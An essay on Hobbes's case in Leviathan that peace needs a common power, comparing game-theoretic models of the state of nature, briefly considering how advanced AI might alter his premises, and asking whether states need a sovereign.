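# Hobbesian coordination problems and advanced AI

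## Hobbes's argument that peace needs a common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, argued that people without a government would live in constant danger from one another. He thought nearly all of them would prefer peace but would fail to get it by agreement alone. They would need a common power, an authority strong enough to make all parties keep their agreements. A court backed by bailiffs does this on a small scale when it makes a landlord and tenant keep to their lease.

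Hobbes's predicament is a collective action problem, in which parties who each act for themselves all end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of cars that pollute less but cost a little more. If every driver bought one, all of them would breathe cleaner air and might think the money well spent, yet each driver saves money by leaving the expense to the others. In a Hobbesian coordination problem, the parties would likewise all be better off with peace or some other mutual restraint, but nobody is in a position to hold them to it.

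In chapters 13 to 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why people cannot simply agree to keep the peace, even though they would all be better off if they did. Exactly where agreement breaks down in his account determines whether artificial intelligence could now do what he thought only a sovereign could.

### From equality to war

Hobbes begins chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, by claiming that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or cleverer than others, but argues that nobody is strong or clever enough to be safe, since the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. His argument for equal mental ability is looser. He says that practical judgment comes from experience, which people gain equally in equal time, and adds, half-jokingly, that everyone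 seems content with his own share of wisdom, which is the usual sign of an equal distribution. The later steps of his argument rely on equal vulnerability, and equal intelligence matters only so far as it contributes to that.

Hobbes also offers a weaker premise than natural equality. Even if nature made people unequal, he writes in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone has to grant the equality. In chapter 14 he writes that without government nobody can tell who is stronger except by fighting. So his argument can hold despite some real inequality, provided the stronger party cannot prove its strength in advance.

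Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps his liberty or life as well. The successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one. Hobbes calls this first cause of quarrel "competition".

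The second cause, diffidence (Hobbes's word for distrust), matters most to his argument. He says that a person who distrusts his neighbours has no protection as reasonable as "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. This reasoning applies to peaceable people as well as aggressive ones. Many, he allows, would be glad to live quietly within modest bounds, but a few enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Someone who only defends himself will not last long against those few, because their power grows and his does not. The modest therefore have to expand as well.

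A few conquerors are enough to start this if the others cannot reliably identify them, and Hobbes thought they could not. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he writes that dissembling and lying make the human heart legible only to God, and that anyone who tries to infer other people's intentions from their actions will mostly err, through too much trust or too much diffidence.

The third cause of conflict is glory. Each person wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and where nobody keeps the peace, he will injure those who don't to force them to respect him, so people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

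Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period when people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, whether or not they are fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. All other time is peace. Most of the damage he describes comes from this lack of assurance. Nobody farms, builds or trades by sea, because nobody can count on keeping what the work produces, and life becomes "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

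The state of nature is Hobbes's name for this condition, in which people or states have no common power over them. He believed that it had never existed over the whole world, but he cited civil wars, the standing military readiness of kings against one another, and "many places of America", a claim about indigenous peoples for which he offers no evidence. For readers who doubt his inference, he points out that a man protected by laws and armed officers still locks his doors against his fellow citizens and his chests against his own servants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* adds a correction, pressed by feminist critics, that a state of nature would be made up of families, and probably clans and congregations, as well as lone individuals, because children owe their parents obedience on Hobbes's own theory. The correction seems right, but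 it barely weakens his argument, because competition, distrust and the pursuit of glory can set small groups against each other too.

### Why promises fail

Hobbes says people in this condition have good reasons to leave it, namely fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work. They can then use reason to find terms of peace, which he calls laws of nature and sets out from chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, onwards.

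Hobbes starts from each person's right to use his own power as he judges best to preserve his life. Since almost anything might help against an enemy, this becomes a right to everything, "even to one another's body". The first law of nature is that each person should seek peace as far as he has hope of getting it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. The second is that he should give up the right to everything when others are willing to do so too, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself.

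The second law requires people to give up their right to all things only if others do too, because anyone who disarms alone makes himself prey. Hobbes later argues more generally that the laws of nature always bind people to want peace, but bind them to act peaceably only where they have enough security that others will do the same. Good intentions are therefore not enough to secure peace, even if everyone has them.

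Agreement seems the obvious way to satisfy the condition, so Hobbes asks what kinds of agreement can work. A cash sale requires little trust because both sides hand over what they owe at once. In what he calls a covenant, at least one side performs later. The hard case is a covenant in which both sides promise now and perform later. Hobbes argues that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void. Whoever performs first betrays himself to an enemy, because he has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, and words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger "without the fear of some coercive power".

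If the same two people live under a common power, their covenant holds, because whoever performs first no longer has a reasonable fear that the other will cheat. The power may never have to punish either of them.

Hobbes adds qualifications that short summaries usually omit. The suspicion that voids a covenant must rest on something that happened after the parties made it, because a danger that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Promises made under threat are binding, even in the state of nature. A prisoner who promises a ransom owes it, and a weak prince must keep a bad peace with a strong one until some new and just cause of fear arises. But no one can bind himself, with or without a sovereign, by a promise not to defend himself against force. As evidence, Hobbes observes that armed men escort criminals to execution even though the criminals had consented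 to the law that condemns them.

Hobbes thinks only two things might hold people to their word before there is a government: fear of the consequences of breaking it and pride in not needing to break it. He considers this pride too rare to rely on. People can fear God, which is why they swear oaths, but he thinks most people fear other people more, and in the state of nature no person is reliably frightening enough to make others keep their word.

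### The Foole's objection

Hobbes's third law of nature is that people keep their covenants. He imagines an objector, the "Foole", who replies that reason directs each person to his own benefit, so breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole's best case is a breach that gains someone so much that he can then ignore the power of everyone else. Seizing a kingdom is the standard example.

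Hobbes first sets aside mutual promises without security on either side, since he has already called these void. He considers only cases in which the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance. In these cases, he says, keeping the covenant is in the promiser's own interest, and he gives two reasons.

Hobbes first argues that if an act could be expected to lead to a person's destruction, a lucky accident does not make it wise. He then explains why a covenant-breaker should expect destruction. In a state of war, nobody can defend himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A person who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable, can join or stay in a defensive alliance only through its members' mistakes, which he cannot sensibly count on. Hobbes rejects rebellion for similar reasons. It will probably not succeed,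 and if it does, it teaches others to take the throne in the same way.

Hobbes concedes more in this reply than he acknowledges. If the threat of exclusion can make it rational to keep a covenant once the other side has performed, then some cooperation is possible without a sovereign. But the threat works only if others discover the breach, identify who committed it and can do without him, and if he still needs them. Small defensive alliances might meet these fairly demanding conditions, but large groups of strangers often would not, and the argument barely applies to secret breaches. Hobbes also relies on the equality premise again. A breach that made someone invulnerable would be worthwhile, but he answers that no one can reasonably expect to become invulnerable.

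Scholars disagree about whether the reply succeeds. Vanderschraaf (2010) opens with a remark by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who holds that the Foole is right if everyone is rational and self-interested and this remains common knowledge. That means each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If people are self-interested but less certain about each other, the prospect of future dealings can keep them honest, and how it does so depends on what they are unsure about. One reason uncertainty helps is that a breach damages a person's reputation only if observers had thought better of them beforehand.

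*Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises how two leading interpreters, Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, reconstruct the argument, but defends Hobbes's conclusion. *Reason and Justice* (2023) attributes the reply's vagueness to a tension Hobbes never resolved between what John Rawls called the rational (roughly, pursuing one's own ends effectively) and the reasonable (roughly, being willing to honour fair terms). For the question of whether peace needs a sovereign, Hobbes's concession matters more than whether his reply to the Foole succeeds. Even on Hobbes's own reasoning, a common power is only one of several possible enforcers who could detect and punish breaches.

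### What the sovereign adds

Hobbes argues in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that alliances cannot replace a common power. Small groups do not give security, because a few extra fighters on either side can decide the outcome, which encourages an attack. How large a group has to be depends on the enemy it fears. Members of a large group who follow their separate judgments hinder one another, and a few well-organised people can subdue them. Alliances formed for one war fall apart after the victory because the common enemy is gone. Hobbes adds that if a great multitude could keep the peace without a common power, so could all mankind, and nobody would need government.

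Bees and ants seem to live together peacefully without a common power. Hobbes gives six reasons why humans cannot do the same, and two matter for the rest of the argument. Among bees the private good and the common good coincide, whereas people enjoy having more than others. People also have language, which some can use to make good look like evil and evil look like good, and so stir up discontent.

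Hobbes's solution is a covenant of every person with every other. Each gives up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same, and each accepts the sovereign's acts as his own. A well-known difficulty is how people who cannot trust covenants could make this one. The sovereign then commands enough combined strength to keep the peace at home and organise defence against enemies abroad. In Standard Ebooks' text, the terror of this power enables the sovereign to "perform" the wills of all. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, which uses the old spelling, has "forme" instead. The second reading fits the argument better, since a ruler who shapes what people are willing to do supplies the assurance that was missing.

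Hobbes's common power has to settle disputes as well as punish. In chapter 15 Hobbes notes that even people who want to obey the laws of nature will disagree over whether someone did a certain act and whether the act broke the law. He argues that nobody is a fit judge in his own case, so the parties must accept an arbitrator who gains nothing from either side's victory, and who may need third-party witnesses in disputes of fact. Hobbes's sovereign finds facts, interprets rules and compels obedience. These tasks could in principle be divided among different bodies, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hobbes thought this would lead to paralysis or civil war.

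### Assurance, temptation and choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for classifying these difficulties. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium because a driver who switches sides alone gains nothing and risks a crash.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, two collectors agree to swap stamps by post and will never deal with each other again. Each is better off keeping his own stamp whether or not the other's arrives, so neither posts anything, though both would have preferred the swap. When many people face the same temptation over a shared good, they may free ride, enjoying the good without contributing to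 it. A driver who keeps a polluting old car while breathing the cleaner air that others have paid for is a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that governments pass pollution laws to force such people to contribute.

An assurance game is easier to resolve. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if it will not. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms uses David Hume's example of two men in a boat with an oar each. Both do best if both row, and neither has any reason to row alone. Neither is tempted to cheat, so each needs only confidence that the other will row.

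Hobbes's text contains both patterns. The modest people of chapter 13, who would live quietly if they could trust their neighbours, look like the rowers. The Foole looks like a collector who keeps his stamp. Hobbes's interpreters have not settled which pattern is fundamental, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further candidates: that people are too short-sighted to follow their long-term interest, or that pride, envy and spite overrule their calmer judgment. The dispute matters in practice because good advice might cure short-sightedness and good information might reassure the rowers, but neither would stop a well-informed collector from keeping his stamp.

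Parties who trust each other to carry out an agreement may still be unable to settle which agreement to make. This problem is easily confused with the problem of assurance, which is about whether each party will do its part. In the game economists call the battle of the sexes, two friends want to spend the evening together. One would rather see a film and the other a football match, but both prefer either plan to going alone. Writers label this game differently, and Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, counts it as a collective action problem but not as a coordination problem. Hobbes addresses the difficulty for things that people can neither divide nor share, recommending that they take turns, draw lots or leave the thing with whoever had it first. A lottery can pick one of several acceptable outcomes, but it cannot make the loser respect the draw, and for that Hobbes would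 again want a common power.

### The points at which AI could matter

Advanced AI here means AI that equals or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, including negotiation, research and military planning. Such systems could change five of the conditions that Hobbes's argument assumes.

Hobbes's argument starts from the premise that people are roughly equal in their vulnerability to one another. If AI let one party defend itself against all the others, or disarm them, that equality would fail. So would Hobbes's assurance that even a large breach of an agreement cannot be expected to benefit the party who commits it. If AI instead gave many more people destructive means, his premise would hold more firmly than it did in 1651.

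Advanced AI could also change what parties know about each other. Distrust grows because it is hard to judge other people's strength and intentions. Machines that monitored compliance or estimated capabilities could reduce that distrust. Machines that fabricated evidence, or were skilled at making good look like evil, would add to it. Skyrms's remark about common knowledge is a reason for caution even about honest transparency, because Hobbes's reply to the Foole relies on uncertainty that parties might lose if they fully understood each other's motives and found only self-interest.

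Hobbes assumes that a promiser stays free to change his mind and that only fear will reliably stop him. A computer program might not be free in that way if others could check in advance how it would act. Where commitment fails, AI might make it easier to detect and punish breaches, whether the punisher is an existing government, the parties themselves, or an AI system they set up for the purpose.

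The last input is who the parties are. Chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, contains a theory of representation that fits AI delegates (AI systems that negotiate or act for a person, firm or state) well. A representative's covenant binds the person he represents, but only within the limits of his commission, and anyone who deals with a representative without knowing his authority does so at his own risk. It is harder to say whether an AI system could be a party in its own right on Hobbes's terms. He rules out covenants with animals because they do not understand speech and so cannot accept a transfer of right. That reason would not obviously exclude a machine that bargains in plain English. However, he also holds that inanimate things, such as a hospital or a bridge, can have representatives but can never authorise anyone themselves, and he might well have classed the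 machine as an inanimate thing.

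## What kind of game the state of nature is

Interpreters of Hobbes have modeled the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game, or some other game, and the choice of model affects what could end the war.

One simplified situation is enough to compare most of the models. Two neighbours each decide whether to strike first or wait, without knowing what the other has decided. Striking stands for what Hobbes calls anticipation. The table shows how good each outcome is for one neighbour, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are only illustrations. Hobbes gives none, and Eggers (2011) points out in *Hobbes and game theory revisited* that Hobbes's text does not settle how likely each outcome is or how much better one is than another.

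| Outcome for one neighbour | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game with a deadlier first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| He strikes, the other waits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both strike | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He waits, the other strikes | 0 | 0 | −4 |

### A single prisoner's dilemma

*Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn 2021) traces the prisoner's dilemma reading to Rawls, who called the state of nature the classical example of that game, and to David Gauthier, whose 1969 book began the game-theoretic study of Hobbes. In this game striking is the dominant choice, meaning that each neighbour does better by striking whatever the other does. A neighbour who strikes gets 4 rather than 3 if the other waits, and 1 rather than 0 if the other strikes. Both therefore strike and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

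The reading has some support in chapter 11, where Hobbes writes that a competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling his rival. The reading also makes war certain, which fits Hobbes's hope of deducing his conclusions as geometers do.

A sovereign can end this war by changing the payoffs. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes describe how punishment by the state lowers the value of anticipating and reduces the loss from waiting. If anyone who strikes can expect a penalty worth more than 1, the payoff of 4 falls below 3 and the payoff of 1 falls below 0, so waiting becomes dominant. The expected penalty is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a sovereign who catches one offender in four needs a penalty above 4.

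The resulting game depends on whom the sovereign punishes. If he punishes people who attack a peaceful neighbour but excuses those who strike in self-defence, he turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Nobody then wants to attack a neighbour who will wait, but striking is still better than waiting if the neighbour is going to strike. Neighbours who distrust each other may therefore go on fighting.

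Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, works through a similar case. A cheat gains 6 if nobody detects him and loses 2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. With a 3/8 chance of detection, his expected payoff is 3, less than the 4 he would get by cooperating with someone who cooperates. So a sovereign who misses most offenders can still remove the temptation to cheat people who cooperate, although each citizen also needs to believe that the others will comply.

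The main defect of the prisoner's dilemma is that it leaves out Hobbes's modest people, since everyone in it would attack a neighbour he knew to be peaceful. Fear doesn't motivate the players either, because each attacks regardless of what he believes about the other. Kavka also doubted that striking first is always advantageous. An attacker exposes himself to his victims' defensive violence and marks himself as the dangerous person everyone should get rid of first.

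It is also hardest here to explain how people without a sovereign could covenant to create one, a familiar problem, since people for whom striking is dominant have no reason to keep that covenant. Eggers replies that Hobbes was trying to persuade the subjects of existing states to obey, and that an inescapable state of nature would only strengthen his case. That seems a fair reading of Hobbes, but it does not help parties, such as states, that have no common power over them now and would have to create one.

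### The repeated dilemma

Kavka and Hampton model the state of nature as a game in which the same people meet repeatedly. This fits Hobbes's reply to the Foole, in which covenant-breakers lose the allies they will need later. Suppose each neighbour waits as long as the other does, and threatens never to cooperate again after a single strike. A neighbour who strikes gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 at every later meeting (1 instead of 3).

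Whether that is worth it depends on the weight, w, that he gives the next meeting relative to this one, which reflects both his patience and the chance that they will meet again. The later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w) in today's terms. They at least equal the gain of 1 when w is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. Two purely selfish neighbours can then keep the peace without a sovereign. Taylor writes in *The Possibility of Cooperation* that the repeated dilemma was central to his earlier critique of the view that public order requires a state.

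Peace is only one of many equilibria. If each neighbour expects the other to strike at every meeting, striking every time is the best reply, however patient they both are. Schaefer and Sohn object that a model compatible with almost any outcome cannot reproduce Hobbes's claim that war is inevitable. If everyone knows that the number of meetings has an upper limit and that everyone is rational, the threat of retaliation no longer keeps the peace. Both strike at the last possible meeting because they have nothing to lose afterwards. Since they will strike then anyway, they also have nothing to lose by striking at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

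Hampton explains the war by short-sightedness. People could cooperate, but some of them mistake a long relationship for a single encounter. Hobbes does not seem to blame the war on such foolishness. Moehler answers that even far-sighted people who expect others to be far-sighted would hesitate, because they lack assurance. A calculation supports him. With w at 1/2, two neighbours who wait until someone strikes each get 6 over the whole relationship. Someone who always strikes gets 5 against such a neighbour, who gets 1, and two people who always strike get 2 each. These are the payoffs of an assurance game. Repetition removes the temptation to cheat, but neither neighbour knows which policy the other has adopted, and waiting is better only if the chance that the other is also waiting is more than one half.

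The threat also works only if the victim survives to carry it out. A neighbour who has been killed or disarmed cannot hurt the attacker by withdrawing cooperation, so someone else has to punish the attack. Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest therefore makes the repeated game less reassuring than the low figure of 1/3 makes it seem.

### The assurance game and the Hobbesian trap

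Moehler bases his own reading on Hobbes's separation of the second and third laws of nature. The second law, on giving up the right to everything, concerns people who would all disarm if they could be sure the others would too. The third, on keeping covenants, concerns the temptation to break them. He thinks this temptation becomes a problem only once society exists, when the sovereign has to punish every breach to deal with the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant when he gains by it.

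In the assurance game in the table, a neighbour who waits can expect 3p, where p is the chance that the other waits. If he strikes, he can expect 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Waiting is therefore at least as good as striking when p is 1/2 or more. If a first strike is deadlier, so that waiting while the other strikes is worth −4 instead of 0, the required chance rises to 5/6. It rises because each neighbour has more to lose by trusting wrongly, even though neither has become greedier or more hostile.

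Later writers call this predicament the Hobbesian trap, or Schelling's dilemma after the economist Thomas Schelling. The usual example is a homeowner with a gun who surprises an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each fears that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear, which gives both a further reason to fire. The incentive to strike first is weaker if the victim can still hit back. If the threat of retaliation cut the value of striking a peaceful neighbour from 2 to 0, and nothing else in the ordinary assurance game changed, a one-in-four chance that the neighbour would wait would be enough to make waiting worthwhile. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike may deter one in this way.

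The assurance game is too hopeful as a reconstruction of Hobbes, because peace is an equilibrium in it and so it does not prove that war must come. Schaefer and Sohn add that real people can talk, signal or move one after the other, and they cite experiments in which communication made cooperation overwhelmingly likely. Hobbes had less faith in words, and the payoffs partly support him. A neighbour would promise peace whether or not he meant to keep it, because even if he had decided to strike, he would get 2 rather than 1 if the other waited.

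Eggers defends Hobbes's conclusion differently. He thinks people who dread death above all would choose whatever avoids the worst possible outcome. Striking guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while waiting might bring 0 or −4, so they strike. This rule produces war, but anyone who followed it consistently would attack even a neighbour who was 99% likely to be peaceful. Eggers concedes that judging whether an attack is rational, all things considered, requires knowing the probabilities.

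### Dominators, moderates and the unravelling of trust

The assurance game also leaves out people who enjoy conquest. Kavka called them dominators and the rest moderates. Eggers follows Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker, who argued that no single game fits a population containing both. Two dominators face a prisoner's dilemma, and two moderates face an assurance game. A dominator and a moderate play what these authors call an assurance dilemma. The dominator strikes whatever the moderate does, and a moderate who knows this strikes too.

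A moderate usually does not know whether a stranger is a dominator or another moderate. Suppose that every dominator strikes and every moderate is prepared to wait. With the deadlier first strike, a moderate needs at least a 5/6 chance that the stranger will wait. If more than one person in six is a dominator, the chance is lower than that, so the moderates strike too, even if most people want peace. If the payoff from waiting while the other person attacks is −100, the required chance rises to 101/102, and one dominator in a hundred is enough to make the moderates strike.

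Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, uses a model of this kind to show how war could become universal even among people most of whom would strictly prefer to cooperate. He identifies the value people place on their own lives as a central cause. Schaefer and Sohn object that his result requires either a substantial share of dominators or an arbitrarily high value on life. Someone who valued life that highly would refuse to take the slightest risk for anybody, and Hobbes himself allowed that the pains of life can lead people to count death as a good. The objection seems right about the extreme case, but it is weaker against the more modest claim, which Schaefer and Sohn accept, that a few dominators can do great harm when people value their lives highly.

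People might also learn to fight from experience. In Vanderschraaf (2006), *War or peace?*, individuals who know little about one another adjust their behaviour after repeated encounters. They may settle into peace or war, depending on where they begin, but even a small percentage of dominators can gradually lead everyone else to imitate them. The model drops the demanding assumption that everyone shares a correct picture of the situation, but its results come from simulation, and for most settings war breaks out only if there are some dominators.

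Schaefer and Sohn think Hobbes's argument for war doesn't depend on dominators, people who enjoy conquest. In chapter 13 he derives war from competition and distrust before he mentions such people, and he introduces them with the word "also". Eggers makes the same point, but notes that Hobbes's later Latin version drops the word and makes the conquerors look like the main reason for anticipation. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, trust can unravel even among people who take no pleasure in defeating others.

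A village of 100 people illustrates how a few aggressors can lead everyone to strike. Ten of them always strike. Ten will wait only if they expect at least 95% of the village to wait, twenty need at least 85%, and sixty need at least 70%. Everyone knows these numbers, but nobody can tell which kind of person a stranger is. At most 90 people will wait, which is too few for those who need 95%, so the number falls to 80. That is too few for those who need 85%, so it falls to 60. The remaining sixty need 70%, so they strike as well. The villagers can work this out before any of them has met a striker.

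The formal model explains these different thresholds. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but people also care how they compare with others. A modest person's satisfaction is m − α|m − n|, where m is his own money, n is the other person's, and α measures how much he dislikes a gap in either direction. Dominators have a negative α and enjoy being ahead.

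With a partner who is certain to cooperate, a modest person gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 3α by defecting. So if his α is below 1/3, he always defects, for the money and without any wish to dominate. If his α is higher, he cooperates when the probability that his partner will cooperate is at least (1 + 3α)/(6α). This threshold is 100% at an α of 1/3, about 83% at 1/2 and 67% at 1, and it never falls below 50%.

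Suppose that α is spread evenly through the population from 0.2 to 1. One person in six has an α below 1/3 and will defect, so nobody can expect more than 83% to cooperate. People with an α below 1/2 need more than that, so they defect too, which leaves only 62.5%. Even the most modest people need 67%, so nobody cooperates. Schaefer and Sohn prove that if the spread runs from any point just below 1/3 up to 1, universal defection is the only equilibrium, however few the unconditional defectors are.

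The result depends on how α is distributed in the population. If α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 2 instead, so that some people mind each dollar of difference as much as losing two dollars, only about 7% always defect, and the unravelling stops with five-sixths of the population still cooperating. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that partial cooperation can survive if people are altruistic enough. War is thus less inevitable than Hobbes believed, though nobody in his state of nature could easily find out which kind of population he lived in. The unravelling also requires everyone to be rational, to know that everyone else is rational, to know that everyone else knows this, and so on, which is a demanding condition for frightened people.

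### Goods that both sides need

Eggers argues that all of these games start too late, because before people come to fear one another, some of them must already have had to fight over something both needed to survive. For example, two starving people may have only enough food to save one. If both give it up, both die, and if only one gives it up, he dies. Neither can be expected to choose certain death, so they fight. Eggers calls this a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses and no mutually cooperative outcome exists. Because people know such encounters happen, even moderates then have a reason to build up power and supplies in advance.

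His argument needs only occasional or local scarcity, which seems plausible. But "zero-sum" is a little too strong. If the winner of the fight might be badly hurt, both would do better to draw lots for the food. The bargaining model of war starts from a similar point about the damage fighting does. However, the loser of the draw would have to accept starvation. Hobbes denies that anyone can bind himself not to defend his life, so he would hardly expect the loser to keep such a promise.

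When moderates compete for something they could live without, Eggers thinks they are playing a different game, chicken. Each would most like to take the thing unopposed, but would rather give way than fight. Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna have proposed chicken as a model of the state of nature in general. Eggers replies that in chicken the certainty of an attack is a reason to hold back, whereas for Hobbes it is the clearest reason to strike first. This seems right as long as giving way is dangerous, but chicken would fit better if attackers reliably spared those who submitted.

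### What would bring peace in each game

Punishment is the most dependable remedy when people don't know which game they are in, because it can restrain dominators as well as reassure moderates. It doesn't have to deter every offender. In the village of 100, if five of the ten strikers became as willing to wait as the largest group, 95 people would wait, which is enough to make each of them willing to. But punishment requires a person or body that is strong enough to inflict it and that the parties trust not to abuse that power.

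Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation without a punisher only if people expect to meet again, can recognise who wronged them and will survive the first breach. They must also expect one another to choose the peaceful equilibrium. Two strangers with one chance to destroy each other meet none of these conditions.

Credible information helps moderates most. If people in Schaefer and Sohn's example, with α spread from 0.2 to 1, could see one another's α, both people in about 69% of pairs would be willing to cooperate, whereas nobody is willing when α is hidden. This would not require punishing anyone or making anyone kinder. The information has to be hard to fake, since an attacker gains by passing for a moderate. Computer programs might be able to use their code as proof. Credible information would not stop a dominator from attacking, because proof that his neighbour is harmless only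 confirms that an attack will bring him 4 instead of 1. Protection can help where information is lacking. If the villagers were harder to hurt, and the largest group came to need only 60% instead of 70%, those sixty people would go on waiting.

A sovereign could protect whichever of the two starving people owned the food, but the other would still starve. They need more food, and Eggers expects a sovereign to help supply it over time, because people who can count on keeping a harvest have a reason to plant one.

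## Whether states need a common power

A sovereign ends the war among his own subjects, but no common power governs him and his neighbours. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes kings as living "in the state and posture of Gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought* (Armitage, 2006) traces his few other remarks on the subject. In a late dialogue by Hobbes on English law, a lawyer says that fear may keep two nations quiet for a time, but that "upon every visible advantage they will invade one another", because no common power exists to punish them.

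If the argument about persons carried over to states unchanged, states would need a sovereign too. Hobbes never proposed one.

### Why Hobbes proposed no world state

Hobbes gives one reason immediately after the passage on gladiators. Kings in this posture "uphold thereby, the Industry of their Subjects". For example, a farmer in Kent can still plant his field while the king's guns point at France. The kings' rivalry therefore does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

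Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, adds that the force that keeps order at home also frightens the neighbours. Even if all states agreed to disarm completely, they would still want enough armed men to keep the peace internally, and other states would then have those men to fear. Bull thinks few people would give up internal security to escape that danger.

Bull also points out that people form commonwealths partly to resist outside attack, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. This explains why Hobbes's individuals might form many states without uniting them into one, but not why they should resist a conqueror who was close to ruling the world. On Hobbes's theory, a subject whose sovereign can no longer protect him may submit to one who can, and Bull finds nothing in *Leviathan* that would make a foreign ruler worse than a native one. Hobbes's theory therefore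 doesn't show how a world state could come about by agreement, and it gives no real objection to one imposed by force.

Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, thinks Hobbes saw better government within states as the remedy for war between them. On this reading, a commonwealth that can secure peace at home is unlikely to wage aggressive war abroad. Grewal has to reconstruct this view, since Hobbes mostly implies it. It is also hard to reconcile with the lawyer's remark about visible advantages, which makes no exception for well-governed nations.

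### How states differ from persons

Hobbes's individuals find anarchy intolerable because each of them can kill any other. Bull, a theorist of international relations, argues that states are less vulnerable and less equal than individuals. He cites Spinoza's point that a person sleeps every night, gets ill and grows old, whereas a commonwealth can post guards who take turns. He also cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war is always a series of blows, with time between them to reconsider. Unlike a murdered man, a defeated state may recover.

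Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have often been safer than countries with long land frontiers. Bull regards this inequality as a basic condition of the order states have built. It lets a few states settle many matters without fearing all the others.

States also meet more of their own needs than a lone person could, since each has farmers, doctors and soldiers who specialise. And they trade, exchange ambassadors and make treaties. Bull associates this last point with followers of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who saw states as a society with crude rules and no government. Hobbes accepted some of those rules. He thought the law of nations was the law of nature applied to states, and that it included safe passage for envoys. But he thought these rules obliged a state to act only when it was safe to do so, while the Grotians thought states had obligations, and an interest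 in preserving their society, that went beyond immediate prudence.

Equality may even have opposite effects on persons and states. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) starts from Hobbes's advice that a commonwealth is large enough when no enemy has an advantage obvious enough to tempt it to attack. Two states with similar numbers of obedient subjects should therefore deter each other, whereas two equally strong individuals would each have reason to strike first. Hobbes never states this himself; Jaede infers it. The inference seems right, but only because a state usually cannot destroy its equal in a surprise attack. If it could, their relative numbers would stop mattering.

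Jaede notices another difference, which is that a state can die while its members live, because they can submit to the victor and become his subjects. This makes conquest less terrible than "death" suggests, though not always. Hobbes writes in his history of the Civil War that Cromwell killed or drove out a great part of the Irish.

### The realist reading and its critics

Realists in international relations hold that states must look after their own security because nobody else will. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its best-known form in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). He separated the immediate causes of a war, such as an ambitious ruler or a disputed province, from the condition that permits it, which is anarchy, the absence of a government over states. Under anarchy, he argued, wars happen because nothing prevents them. In *Theory of International Politics*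 (1979) he added that states that want only to survive will tend to balance against whichever power threatens to dominate.

This claim is weaker than Hobbes's about persons. A permissive condition is present in peace as well as war, so it cannot explain why France and Germany fought in 1914 and have not fought since 1945. Waltz accepted that particular wars have other causes, but he denied that anyone could remove the possibility of war while leaving anarchy in place.

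Writers often call this view Hobbesian, but historians have objected for decades. Hanson (1984) observes in *Thomas Hobbes's "highway to peace"* that Waltz's 1959 book does not cite Hobbes's text. Armitage finds that nineteenth-century students of Hobbes ignored his views on international relations, and that he became the classic theorist of international anarchy only in the twentieth century, after scholars had agreed that the international realm was anarchic. Lechner argues that realists exaggerate the likeness between states and individuals. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* argues that critics of realism have used an invented "ultra-realist" Hobbes as an easy target.

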